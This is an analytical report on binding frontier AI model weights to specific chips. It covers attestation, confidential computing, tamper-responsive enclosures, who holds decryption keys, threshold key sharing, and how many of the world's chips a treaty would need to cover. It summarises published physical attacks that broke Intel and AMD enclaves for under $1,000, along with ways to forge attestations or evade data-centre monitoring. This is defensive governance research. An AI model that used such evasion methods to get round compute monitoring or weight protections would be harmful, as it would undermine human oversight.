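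Random inspection offers little protection because one compromised chip is enough to defeat the lock. Aarne and Petrie calculate that testing one in every thousand finished devices would have a 63 percent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 sabotaged in the factory. By the same formula, the chance of catching a single compromised device is 0.1 percent.

A state could also report that a chip had failed and then take it apart. AI chips fail often enough that the report would not look suspicious. Aarne and Petrie would require owners to dispose of failed devices verifiably, for example by sending them to a trusted facility for destruction. Chips could also log when they were switched off, and owners would have to explain the gaps.

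The chip maker is another weak point, because its certificate is the main evidence that a listed key belongs to a real chip. Gloria Z points out that anyone who controls the certifying keys could produce valid attestations without a chip. A government that controlled those keys could list an ordinary computer's key, and that computer would then decrypt the weights. China would have particular reason to worry, because Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American.

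Aarne and Petrie suggest that each of two rival blocs could make its own security processor. Every device would contain both processors and would lock down if their outputs differed. Each bloc could also supply its own enclosure, with one inside the other. They think duplicating the parts might be affordable if it raised the cost of security from, say, 5 to 10 percent. Gloria Z places more hope in open chip designs that anyone can inspect. Several exist, and some are in commercial products, but manufacturing remains opaque. Gloria Z lists trust in the manufacturers' keys among the problems with no settled solution.

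Inspectors can directly check only the last premise, that the chips are where the state says they are. MIRI says inspectors could visit data centres, count chips and install cameras almost immediately with current technology, if governments let them in.

Chips could also report their location remotely. A server sends a chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its key, and the server measures the delay. Because nothing travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within a millisecond must come from less than 150 kilometres away. Several servers can narrow down the area, though not to a particular building. But if a state extracts the key, another machine can answer from the declared site while the chip works somewhere else.

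The premises are not independent, because someone who steals a single chip's key can use it both to decrypt the weights and to fake that chip's location.

### What the listed chips are doing

Knowing where a model can run doesn't reveal how a state is using it. Staff at a military headquarters could be prompting a model that runs in a declared civilian data centre.

Scher and Thiergart suggest that one country could write a classifier, a small model that checks prompts and answers for forbidden content, and the other country would have to run it. The classifier would report only whether each request was permitted, to leak as little information as possible. They estimate that it would add less than 10 percent to the cost of running the model. It could miss many violations and still be useful, because a state seriously breaking the treaty would probably need many requests, and catching even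 one would have significant consequences.

The hard part is making sure that every request goes through the classifier. Locking could help, because if the only program that can decrypt the weights has the classifier built in, nobody can use the model without running the classifier. The other government would have to approve that program, and the inspected state must not have its own copy of the weight key.

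Gloria Z's main concern is work that the attestations don't cover. An attestation describes one virtual machine, a software-defined computer that shares a physical server with others. The operator could start a second virtual machine on the same hardware and run a different model there, or the same model without monitoring. In a data centre with 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10^15 operations a second, diverting 1 percent of the capacity would take about 100 days to reach 10^24 operations, the strict threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty.

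Locking would close part of this gap. The second virtual machine could not run the locked model without the weight key, but it could still train a new model or run one that the state had never declared. Gloria Z suggests detecting this by measuring power use and network traffic, and by repeating randomly chosen workloads to see whether the results match. An inspector could also demand a quick calculation that a GPU could finish in time only if the declared weights were already in its memory. These are all forms of monitoring, and Gloria Z says there is still no settled way to show that a data centre has declared everything it does.

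Locking looks more useful as an addition to a monitored data centre than as a replacement for one. The main danger in such a building is that an insider will help the host country take a copy of the weights. If the weights are encrypted to the chips inside, the insider would also have to get the key or smuggle out a chip, and inspectors can notice a missing chip.

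## Which attackers the designs can withstand

Each proposal for hardware-bound weights is designed to resist a particular kind of attacker. A remote thief can reach the servers only through a network. An insider works for the developer or the data centre and may have physical access to the machines. A cloud operator owns the machines but risks losing customers if it steals the weights. A state may own both the building and the chips, and can order everyone inside to help.

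| Proposal | Strongest attacker it should stop | Who controls the building | Physical protection it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's trusted accelerators | An intruder in the host computer, or cloud staff | Cloud company | Not specified |
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design | A cloud company that controls every server | Cloud company | Whatever commercial chips provide |
| RAND's SL4 | A leading state's intelligence agency | Developer or its cloud company | A TEE that resists physical attack, among other layers |
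| Secure weight module | The most capable states | Developer or its cloud company | An enclosure that erases its secrets |
| RAND's secure inference data centre | The most capable states | Someone the weights' owner trusts | The building |
| AIGovTool | A borrower who owns the server | The attacker | An ordinary Intel enclave |
| FlexHEG | A state that owns the chips | The attacker | An enclosure that destroys the chip |
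| Model locking | The developer who trained the model | The attacker | Modified chips |
| Scher and Thiergart's chip-bound weights | A state that owns the chips | The attacker | Chips hardened against key extraction |

All of these designs would make it harder to steal weights over a network. The security proposals mostly assume that whoever runs the building housing the chips will at least keep strangers out, but in AIGovTool and the governance and treaty proposals, the chip has to resist that operator.

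Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the cloud company as a potential thief, but a developer who rents servers also relies on the company's guards to keep everyone else away from the hardware. A government might also turn an honest cloud company into an attacker. Goodin (2025) writes in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* that it is unclear whether a valid subpoena could force a provider to attack its own enclaves.

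### What possession gives an attacker

A thief on the network has to avoid detection, because the developer can cut off an intruder it notices. Someone who owns the server can take as long as they like, because only their own staff are there to see the attack. They can open the case, attach instruments, and ruin several machines while learning, then start again on another.

Petrie and Aarne distinguish covert adversaries, who cheat only if they expect to go undetected, from overt ones, who don't care about detection. A company evading domestic regulation would be covert. It would have to limit the work to a few trusted employees, because anyone involved might report it. Dozens of people nevertheless took part in Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. A state secretly breaking a treaty might use hundreds of people, and a state that had openly abandoned the treaty might use thousands of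 technical experts.

The number of chips an attacker has to break also matters. If a defence made each chip cost $1 million to break, unlocking 10,000 chips to evade a licensing scheme would cost $10 billion, which would deter almost anyone. But an attacker who wanted only the weights would need to break just one chip, paying $1 million for a model that may have cost $78 million or more to train.

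Petrie and Aarne argue that the hardware doesn't have to be unbreakable, as long as breaking it costs most attackers more than they would gain. That standard is reasonable for licences but very demanding for the weights of a frontier model.

### Breaking commercial enclaves for under $1,000

Companies that relied on enclaves used to argue that physical attacks needed a laboratory and expensive equipment. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) showed that someone with physical access could learn an enclave's secrets by watching the connection between a processor and its memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) cites a cost of around $170,000 for such a setup.

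In autumn 2025, academics published three much cheaper attacks on the same connection. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, extracted the key that signs Intel's attestations, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. TEE.fail, from the same two universities, then extended that work to newer servers.

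| Attack | Reported equipment cost | Enclaves affected | What fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV, with DDR4 memory | Mainly integrity, the guarantee that nobody can alter protected data |
| WireTap | About $1,000 | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Mainly confidentiality, including the attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with newer DDR5 memory | Confidentiality, and Intel's attestation as a whole |

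The Hacker News (2025) contrasts integrity with confidentiality, but the difference is only one of emphasis, since KU Leuven's team also extracted sensitive information.

TEE.fail matters most for hardware-bound weights because it undermines key release. Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that Intel's service rated as fully up to date. With it, they could sign attestations for programs running without protection. The attack also requires control of the operating system, which a server's operator already has but an outsider would have to gain.

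The researchers got round GPU attestation without breaking Nvidia's GPUs. An Nvidia attestation report isn't tied to the virtual machine using the GPU, so once the team had forged the Intel part, they could present a report from a GPU in a different computer as their own. They ran two applications outside any TEE, including an interface to a language model, and still passed Nvidia's check.

If a design sends the weight key to an enclave on the main processor, a thief could probably get the key with a forged Intel attestation and a borrowed GPU report. A design in which only the accelerator can decrypt the weight key looks safer, because borrowing a GPU's report doesn't give the thief the GPU's private key.

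The team's demonstrations targeted blockchain services and hosting tools, not a frontier model. But researchers have extracted weights from enclaves before. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that recovered weights by exploiting patterns in encrypted data.

### How the vendors responded

The processor makers do not plan to fix the problem in current chips. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a security announcement, confirms that the attack works on its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and on Xeon 6, and repeats that such attacks are outside the scope of what its enclaves protect against. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigation for the same reason. Nvidia told Goodin that physical controls, together with protections such as Intel's TDX, reduce the risk to GPUs, but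 the researchers had just broken TDX, leaving only the physical controls.

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists "basic physical attacks" among the threats that Nvidia's confidential mode addresses, and excludes only sophisticated ones. One stated goal is to prevent a device inserted on the connection to DDR memory from leaking data or code, which seems to cover attacks like TEE.fail. But the paper leaves the protection of the server's main memory to the processor makers, and Intel and AMD exclude this kind of attack. A developer could easily assume that one of the three companies protects against it when none of them does.

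Nertney and Mandakolathur also disclose that on older eight-GPU servers, those of the H100's generation, data passes between the GPUs unencrypted even in confidential mode. During inference, most of that data should be intermediate results rather than weights, but it is still exposed to someone with access to the machine.

Customers have also misunderstood what enclaves protect against. Goodin quotes an Anthropic post saying that an enclave "includes protections against physical attacks". He also found more than a dozen organisations, besides those he names, making confusing, misleading or false claims.

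The affected processors always encrypt the same data with the same key into the same ciphertext, so an observer can recognise repeats. Intel's early enclaves used a stronger method, but for only a few hundred megabytes of memory. Server enclaves have to protect a terabyte or more, and the stronger method slows the machine down badly at that size. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot change the encryption in existing processors with an update.

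These results matter most for AIGovTool, which ran on a third-generation Xeon with SGX, the platform Intel names as the target of WireTap and Battering RAM. The borrower also physically held the server, so a borrower with $1,000 of equipment might now be able to forge an attestation, receive the model unprotected and ignore the query limit.

Physical attacks such as TEE.fail don't help a thief who has only network access. Goodin acknowledges that large cloud companies guard their buildings well, but KU Leuven researchers list maintenance staff among the possible attackers, and one version of the TEE.fail equipment fits in a briefcase.

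### One key on ten thousand chips

Suppose N chips share one weight key, and an attacker independently compromises each with probability p. Compromising any one chip exposes the key, so the chance of losing it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is 0.0001, that chance is about 63 percent with 10,000 chips and about 10 percent with 1,000. To reduce it to 1 percent with 10,000 chips, p would have to be about one in a million.

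Secret Network, a blockchain service that runs on SGX, is an example of this problem. All the computers that validate its transactions share one master key. Working on a separate copy of the system, Chuang and colleagues extracted a private key from a single node's enclave and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the confidential data of the whole network. After WireTap, Secret Network restricted itself to a list of trusted nodes and stopped accepting new ones, which should reduce both N and p.

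The formula assumes that chips fail independently, but real chips share designs. Correlation alone would reduce the risk. If all 10,000 chips could only fail together, with the same p of 0.0001, they would be no riskier than one chip. However, a shared flaw can raise p for every chip at once. In February 2025, according to Unmitigated Risk, Google found a weakness in how AMD processors check the signatures on their microcode (low-level instructions inside the chip). The weakness let an attacker load malicious microcode.

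Using fewer chips does not reduce the risk from a flaw they all share. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that an attacker finds a flaw that opens every chip, in addition to the independent risk. With 10,000 chips, this raises the total risk from 63 to 65 percent. With 10 chips, the independent risk is only 0.1 percent, but the total is still just over 5 percent.

Giving each chip its own key does not solve the problem either, because every chip key unwraps the same weight key. Encrypting a separate copy of the weights for each chip, under a different weight key, would also fail, because all the copies decrypt to the same model. An attacker who extracts the plaintext from one chip would not need the keys for the other 9,999.

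Splitting the model across chips helps more. If a one-terabyte model is spread across 13 H100s and each chip can decrypt only its own share, compromising one chip exposes a thirteenth of the weights. This protects well against an occasional accident or a single corrupt technician, but an attacker who can break chips at will can get the whole model by breaking all 13.

Tamper response makes each attempt less likely to succeed, and a failed attempt loses the attacker the chip, which wipes or destroys itself. An insider might get only one try, but a state that owns the chips can keep going. If one attempt in 20 succeeds and the rest destroy the chip, a state that tries 60 times has a 95 percent chance of getting the key and uses up 0.6 percent of a 10,000-chip data centre. Petrie and Aarne suggest that chips should regularly signal that they are intact, so that someone can investigate any that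 stop signalling, but 60 breakdowns among 10,000 AI chips would not look unusual.

### When the guards work for the attacker

Most of the designs combine protections on the chip with guards, inspections, seals and limits on outgoing data. Each of these measures works well against some attackers, but an attacker who owns the building is harder to stop, and the measures may not work in that case.

Intel and AMD assume that their processors are kept in guarded buildings, which stop most outsiders and many insiders. But a remote customer has trouble confirming that the guards exist. Daniel Genkin, one of the TEE.fail researchers, told Goodin that a user cannot tell whether a server is in a reputable facility or "an attacker's basement". Chuang and colleagues say that several blockchain services are now adding location checks, or lists of individual processors in places known to be secure.

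Security standards for AI data centers are incomplete. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft, covers only the computing environment and leaves the site perimeter, the building, the supply chain and the staff to a separate project.

If the owner is the adversary, the guards work for the attacker. Other countries would then have to supply guards of their own, as in the monitored data centres that Scher and Thiergart favour.

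Random inspections are unlikely to catch a single compromised chip. Some attacks also leave inspectors nothing to find, and KU Leuven says that Battering RAM leaves no trace. A state that decides to break a treaty openly can also refuse to admit inspectors.

Tamper-evident enclosures would probably have made the 2025 attacks much harder. All three depended on reaching the connection between the processor and its memory. If a sealed box surrounded both, as FlexHEG proposes, the attacker would have to open the box first. The risk of being caught might deter a technician in someone else's data centre, or an owner who expects an inspection and wants to stay in a treaty, but not an owner who no longer cares about being caught. Petrie and Aarne add that some seals from the Cold War can apparently be defeated.

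An enclosure that responds to tampering is the only one of these physical measures that could stop a determined owner in time, but there is little evidence that it would. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, IBM and a company called Private Machines sold the four devices on the market with level 4 certification, the highest rating under the US FIPS 140 standard. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, though researchers had extracted a key from an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne still think that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available, and say it is difficult to estimate how much it would cost a state to defeat each additional device.

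Those products protect cryptographic processors, which are much easier to cool than an AI chip giving off up to 1,200 watts. For air-cooled AI chips, Petrie and Aarne suggest passing the air through metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path, with radio sensors to detect changes in the foam's shape.

Another proposed design makes the enclosure part of the key. The device measures the electrical properties of a mesh in the enclosure's walls and derives a secret from them, so cutting the mesh destroys the secret, and no battery is needed. But deriving the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks without other sensors. A skilled attacker may also be able to read the key as it passes through ordinary circuits during use.

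Limits on outgoing data work best against remote thieves and insiders, who have to move the weights out unnoticed. They are less effective against the building's owner, who controls the cables and can carry a drive out of the door. FlexHEG would put the limit inside the enclosure, where it would also apply to the owner unless the enclosure was breached.

### What would settle the dispute

When the attacker owns the hardware, most of these defences depend on how well the enclosure resists attack, which has to be tested by experiment. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists protection against state-level tampering as an open challenge. The most useful evidence would be public attempts to break a hardened accelerator running at full power. The testers should have full documentation, months of time and plenty of devices to destroy, as a hostile owner would.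 They should report how much it cost to extract the first key and then the second, and whether inspectors could tell afterwards which devices the testers had opened.

Petrie and Aarne cite a small precedent in which Raspberry Pi, a maker of inexpensive computers, publicly challenged people to hack one of its chips and then published the results.

Even a good test could not confirm a success rate as low as the 0.0001 used above. If 60 independent attempts all failed, the true rate could still be as high as about 5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Showing that it was below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 failed attempts. Tests are better at finding a flaw that opens every device, which is also more dangerous.

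A successful test attack would also be more informative than a failed one. If a university team extracted a key for a few thousand dollars, nobody could sensibly rely on that enclosure against a state. But a state might succeed where the team failed, especially if it had helped to design the hardware. Petrie and Aarne warn that a participating state could introduce subtle weaknesses, such as making the enclosure vulnerable to a particular kind of laser attack.

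Today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against side-channel attacks, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the think tank IAPS that draws on 21 experts. It is also hard for independent researchers to study, according to the report, because the designs are proprietary. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) say the same secrecy makes Nvidia's security claims hard to check. IAPS wants the US defence research agency DARPA to appoint two programme managers, one for the security of AI hardware and one for its physical supply chain.

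A government laboratory could imitate a state attacker more closely than a university can, but it would probably classify its findings. A rival government would have little reason to trust a reassuring summary of them. For a treaty, each side would need to choose devices at random from the production line and attack them in its own laboratories.

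## Who holds the keys and which chips must take part

Even a perfect enclosure would leave open who may authorise decryption and how many of the world's chips must take part. These choices are linked because each additional chip gives more power to whoever authorises decryption.

### Three powers behind one lock

Before a hardware-bound model can run, the chip must be certified as genuine, the program that will handle the weights must be approved, and the weight key must be released. Different organisations usually control these three steps, though proposals often discuss "the keys" as if one party controlled them all.

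Suppose a key server releases the key to the weights to any certified chip running approved code. An honest user then needs the cooperation of whoever certifies chips, whoever approves code and whoever runs the key server, but a thief may need to corrupt only one of them. The chip certifier could certify an ordinary computer that only pretends to run approved code, the code approver could approve a program that writes out the weights, and the server's operator could copy the key. Dividing these powers therefore lets each holder block legitimate use without making theft any harder, unless the holders check one another. For example, a key server that also kept a list of individual chips would reject a fake chip that wasn't on the list, even if it had been certified.

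| Proposal | Who certifies the chips | Who approves the code | Who releases the weight key |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's trusted accelerators | Presumably the chip maker | Not specified | Developer, by encrypting to chosen GPUs |
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design | Chip maker | Developer, with other parties free to audit | Developer's key server, a cloud key service or an enclave |
| RAND's SL4 | Presumably the chip maker | Developer | The TEE that generated the key |
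| Secure weight module | Not settled | Mostly fixed in the circuits | Not settled |
| AIGovTool | Intel | Custodian | Custodian, who sends the model itself |
| FlexHEG | Chip maker, perhaps under international oversight | Anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states | The chips, to recipients the developer picks within the rules |
| Model locking | Not specified | Not specified | A regulator, a treaty body, a consortium of safety evaluators, or several parties jointly |
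| Scher and Thiergart's chip-bound weights | Presumably the chip maker | Not specified | Not specified |

The chip-bound weights in the last row are intended for use in a treaty, and a rival government would probably ask first about the two missing entries.

Control of the weight key can give an oversight body only limited power over a model. Under model locking, the body decides whether the model may leave the developer's secured chips, but researchers can still train and test it on those chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that the lock doesn't stop a developer from misusing its own model internally.

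### What the chip maker holds by default

Gekker and colleagues write that key management in systems based on TEEs "defaults to the hardware vendor". They think the secure weight module may need a different arrangement, and that its designers should decide early who generates, holds and replaces the keys.

Gekker and colleagues discuss keys that sign attestations together with keys that encrypt weights, but their point fits the first kind better. The chip maker creates the chip key and signs the certificate that authenticates it. It also controls the lowest layer of code, since many chips will start only with firmware that the manufacturer has signed, as Petrie and Aarne explain. A developer that audits every line of its own program still depends on that firmware. But the weight key need not go to the chip maker, because the developer can keep it on its own server.

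RAND takes the opposite approach to the weight key. At SL5 it bans backup keys, so a lost key cannot be recovered, and no person can release the key. Employees therefore cannot sell it, and a company can truthfully tell a government that it has nothing to hand over.

Even under RAND's rule, the developer must confirm that a sealed device is real before loading weights into it, and may have to rely on the chip maker to do so. If the chip maker's certificate is the only proof, a dishonest chip maker, or one acting on its government's orders, could trick the developer into loading the weights into a fake. The developer would then have the drawbacks of both arrangements, with secrecy that depends on another company and no way to recover from a lost key. Keeping the model in several devices reduces the risk from a lost key. To guard against a fake device, the developer would need evidence from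 someone other than the chip maker, such as an inspector who had watched the device being built.

### The case for each holder

The developer is the natural holder of the weight key if the aim is to prevent theft. It already has the weights, so giving it the key creates no new risk, and it loses the most from a leak. But a developer that holds the key can't use the lock to restrict itself, and its government can order it to decrypt the weights. If the developer went bankrupt and nobody kept the key server running, customers' encrypted copies would stop working at the next restart.

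A chip maker could offer one service to every developer, and it already has some of the technology. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Intel's On Demand scheme, which lets Intel activate features of a Xeon processor after selling it. The objection is that this would concentrate control, so a stolen root key or an order from one government could affect every model that runs on that maker's chips. A chip maker that also released weight keys would hold most of all three powers, with no other party to check it.

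Cloud companies are good at keeping services running, so they suit developers who worry most about losing access to their weights. They are poor key holders if the developer thinks the cloud company itself might steal the weights, because the company would then have the encrypted file, the data center and the key.

A regulator that held the keys would have no commercial reason to copy a model and could use judgement that a chip lacks, but it might favour certain companies or give in to threats. It would also hold many companies' keys together. The keys to 100 frontier models would fill 3.2 kilobytes, and a spy who copied them would then need only the encrypted files to obtain all 100 models.

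Regulators can have power over chips without holding any weight keys. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, describes firmware that disables an AI chip unless it has an unused licence from a regulator. A thief who broke into the regulator's systems could forge licences but would not get any weights. The worse danger is that the regulator stops issuing licences, which would disable lawful users' chips along with everyone else's.

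Some vetoes come from technical details that look harmless. For example, if chips must confirm their location with a trusted "landmark" server before they will work, whoever runs the server can disable a chip by not responding to its request. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests making these requests anonymous and having chips accept landmarks run by several states.

### Three keyholders out of five

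If no single holder is acceptable, several parties can share control of the weight key. In a 3-of-5 arrangement, five parties each receive a share of the key, and any three can combine their shares to recover it.

The usual method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, hides the key in a curve. In a small example, the key is 6 and all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 13. The owner picks a random curve that equals 6 at x = 0, such as 6 + 4x + 2x². The five parties receive its values at x = 1 to x = 5, which are 12, 9, 10, 2 and 11. The parties with the first three values can recover the key by calculating 3 × 12 − 3 × 9 + 10 = 19, which leaves a remainder of 6. Two parties can learn nothing about the key, because for each of the 13 possible keys exactly one such curve passes through their two points. Real weight keys need much larger numbers but work the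 same way.

If two of the five parties refuse to cooperate, the other three can still release the key, though all three must agree. Three refusals block it. (Aarne and Petrie put the number of votes needed to block a k-of-n decision at n − k, which would be two here, but the correct number is n − k + 1.)

A lost share has the same effect as a permanent refusal. After two losses, any remaining party can block recovery of the key, and after three, the key can't be recovered. The parties should therefore replace lost shares while at least three survive. Old shares still work after new ones are issued, so a thief who collects three old shares can recover the key. Every party therefore has to destroy its old share, and the others have to trust that it did.

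The number of signatures required determines whether the key is more likely to leak or to be lost. Suppose each party has a 5 percent chance of leaking its share and a 5 percent chance of losing it, independently of the others. With a single keyholder, both risks are 5 percent. If three of five parties must sign, both fall to about 0.1 percent. If all five must sign, a leak becomes almost impossible, but the chance of losing the key rises to about 23 percent. Real parties are less independent, since five allied governments might give in to the same pressure, and five companies might keep their shares in the same model of hardware security module.

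If the parties combine their shares of the weight key on an ordinary computer, whoever controls that computer can copy the key and use it regardless of later votes. It is safer to keep the key in a tamper-resistant device that releases it to a chip only after checking three signatures. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention joint release as an option for more advanced versions of model locking but do not say how many parties should take part or where the key would be kept. Even with a good design, a vote to release the key is hard to reverse, because a chip that has received it can keep decrypting until it restarts or the rules require it to ask again.

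### Vetoes over the rules

Several proposals require unanimous approval of what chips may do. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes "multiparty control", in which the chips for a training run start working only after every party has cryptographically approved the workload. In Aarne and Petrie's basic plan for FlexHEG, a small group of major states, called approvers, must all sign any change to the rules on the chips.

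Unanimity prevents a majority of states from targeting one. Under majority voting, they could pass a rule that slowed down a type of chip used mainly by one country, perhaps to force it to share its technology. But unanimity also lets the approver least worried about risk decide how strict the rules can be, and a larger group takes longer to agree. Aarne and Petrie suggest giving smaller states one collective signature, so that they could take part without adding dozens of vetoes.

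Vetoes are more dangerous when the rules have an expiry date, because every chip locks if the approvers cannot agree on the next version in time. A state that had secretly learned to bypass the restrictions on its own chips could refuse to sign and disable everyone else's.

Aarne and Petrie would therefore let fewer approvers extend the current rules than are needed to change them. If an extension needs a majority, two of three approvers can refuse to extend the rules unless the third meets their demands. But if one signature is enough, a state could agree to stricter rules in public, secretly extend the old ones, and keep using them in some of its data centres. One possible remedy is to keep each approver's signing key in a FlexHEG processor that numbers everything it signs, so that a state could not sign two conflicting versions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to later research.

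The number of signatures required should depend on which mistake would be worse, so releasing weights and keeping chips licensed need different thresholds. Mistakenly approving the release of weights may be irreversible, which favours requiring many signatures. For licences that keep chips running, the greater threat is a malicious refusal. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough, so nobody's chips would stop unless all of those states agreed to withhold one.

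### How much coverage each aim needs

Encrypting weights can prevent theft even if almost none of the world's chips take part in the scheme. Chips outside it lack the key to decrypt the weights, so no one has to find them. A developer with 1,000 suitable accelerators can protect a model even if the millions of others in the world have no security features.

The choice of which chips must take part starts to matter when an unencrypted copy of the weights exists or when somebody trains a different model, because either can run on any capable chip outside the scheme.

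| Aim | Chips that must take part | What chips outside the scheme can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent theft of one model | Those the owner runs it on | Nothing with that model while the weight key is secret |
| Lend a model to a customer | The customer's server | The same |
| Know everywhere one model can run | The listed chips | Run any unencrypted copy |
| Check how one company trains its models | That company's chips | Train models elsewhere |
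| Prevent all training above a limit | Nearly all data-centre AI chips | Train smaller models, or larger ones if someone gathers enough chips |
| Prevent anyone from running an unapproved model | Nearly all chips able to run it | Run it |

Advocates do not always emphasize that some benefits depend on nearly all high-performance AI chips taking part. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* introduces its list of regulatory benefits, from limits on training to encrypted weights, with the words "if implemented in all high-performance AI accelerators". Limits on training do need nearly all of these chips to take part, but encrypting weights to prevent theft does not.

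Scher and Thiergart discuss the most demanding aim under the heading "Widely applied chip restrictions". An authority that governed nearly all the world's AI chips could restrict them to training or running approved models. Governing even a substantial fraction of them could increase confidence that nobody was running an unapproved model. Scher and Thiergart rate the idea's feasibility as "medium" and estimate that it would take two to six years to design and implement, though these estimates are rough, like their others.

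They are most uncertain about which chips would need the restrictions. If running the model takes a lot of hardware, say more than 64 cutting-edge AI chips, they think the approach may be feasible but would be very difficult. If the model can run on consumer hardware, they think bringing all of that hardware under an authority is probably infeasible. They add that if consumer hardware runs the model much more slowly than data-centre chips, restricting only the data-centre chips could still be effective.

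### One uncovered server

Accelerators with 192 gigabytes of memory are no longer unusual, and servers commonly hold eight accelerators. A server with eight of the 192-gigabyte accelerators has 1,536 gigabytes in total, so it could hold a leaked one-terabyte model and have 536 gigabytes left for users' prompts and intermediate results.

This is far from the case that Scher and Thiergart considered feasible. Sixty-four accelerators with 192 gigabytes each hold about 12.3 terabytes, so memory alone would require that many only if a model's weights took up more than 12 terabytes. A model also needs fewer chips as chips improve. A one-terabyte model needs 13 H100s but only six of the 192-gigabyte accelerators. Storing each weight in four bits instead of two bytes reduces that to two accelerators, or to about eight gaming cards with 32 gigabytes each, though the cards would have almost no memory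 left for prompts.

Suppose there were 10 million capable accelerators in the world and a treaty covered 99 percent of them. A cheat would have to collect a good part of the remaining 100,000 to attempt a very large training run, which other governments might notice, but would need only eight chips to run a leaked model. The uncovered chips could run 12,500 copies at once, and preventing even one copy from running would require coverage above 99.9999 percent.

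Even if a few chips were left out, very high coverage would limit the scale at which someone could run a model on them. One server can answer only so many requests, so its owner could not replace a country's office workers or run a popular chatbot. How much this limit helps depends on the threat. Automating a large research programme would probably take thousands of servers, but one might be enough for a small group planning a cyberattack.

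In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Aarne and Petrie accept that the technology could effectively govern only the frontier, but argue that this may be enough. They reason that whoever has the most computing power should also have the best models, and can use them to defend against people with less. The argument is plausible where better AI helps defence as much as attack. It is weaker for a stolen frontier model, because the thief then has the same model as the defenders, though fewer copies of it.

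### Old chips, gaming cards and missing makers

A law requiring new hardware would not cover chips that already exist. Petrie and Aarne's estimate of how long FlexHEG chips would take to displace older ones is for frontier development. Old chips can run a finished model long after they stop being competitive for training new ones, so replacing the chips that could run leaked weights would probably take longer.

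Firmware could reach existing chips much sooner. Petrie estimates that chips with certain common security features could support licensing within a year, and public documents suggest that the H100 already has those features. The system would be open to physical attack. One known method disturbs a chip's voltage at the exact moment when it checks the signature on its firmware, so that the check wrongly passes. Petrie expects physical attacks to be difficult to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. That difficulty is a good defence against an unlicensed training cluster, but a much weaker one against a single server with a leaked model, where the attacker needs to succeed on only eight chips.

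Manufacturers could also add hardware to chips they have already sold. Petrie and Aarne suggest plugging a guarantee processor into a spare expansion slot, or replacing the network card or the small controller that manages the server. Added parts are easier to disconnect than circuits built into the chip, unless a sealed enclosure surrounds everything.

Somebody would first have to find the old chips. Aarne and Petrie propose taking a census based on manufacturers' sales records and existing government registries, then recalling some of the chips to retrofit them. They expect good results because a few multinational companies own most of the chips. But a government could pressure companies to falsify their records, and an owner planning to cheat has a strong incentive to report chips as lost. Licences would help because an authority could publicly refuse to renew them for missing chips, but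 a missing chip that had never received the licensing firmware would keep working.

Aarne and Petrie would exempt all consumer GPUs. They acknowledge that the best gaming cards are not dramatically less powerful for AI than data-centre chips and may be better value. But they argue that inspectors and intelligence agencies would notice anyone buying enough of them for a large cluster, and that small-time criminals with a few cards would be unlikely to obtain the weights of a powerful model. The second argument assumes that the locks on the weights work, so the exemption is reasonable as part of a working scheme but offers no protection if the weights leak.

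Training might also become less dependent on large clusters. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Google DeepMind research in which training split across separate groups of chips achieved similar results with about a hundredth of the usual communication between groups. That would make scattered uncovered chips more useful. Aarne and Petrie, however, think it unlikely that anyone will ever use large numbers of home computers to train models that are very powerful for their time.

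Chip makers that refuse to take part keep adding to the stock of uncovered chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* assumes that a group of states controls all production of the latest AI chips and could therefore require security features on all of them. This control is less complete for chips that are merely good enough to run a model, and China already makes its own AI chips. Aarne and Petrie concede that the technology cannot stop a country with independent chip production from making unrestricted chips. The thresholds would have to be renegotiated continually.

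The United States has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China has about 15 percent, according to figures Gomes cites from the research group Epoch AI. Because computing power is this concentrated, an agreement between those two governments could cover about nine-tenths of it, which would be a strong basis for limiting large training runs.

Many chips could still escape the rules through smuggling. Aarne and Petrie regard the US export rules of October 2023 as evidence that a government can define AI chips well enough, because buyers turned from legal workarounds to widespread smuggling. Gomes describes one network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before the US Department of Justice broke it up. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips. Even if all of them were H100s,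 which have less memory than H200s, they could hold roughly 400 copies of a one-terabyte model.

### Weights that anyone can download

Developers who publish their weights cannot choose a keyholder, because published weights have no key. As Gomes notes, people already run compressed versions of many published models at home. In February 2026, the smaller Qwen3.5 models came with official instructions for doing so.

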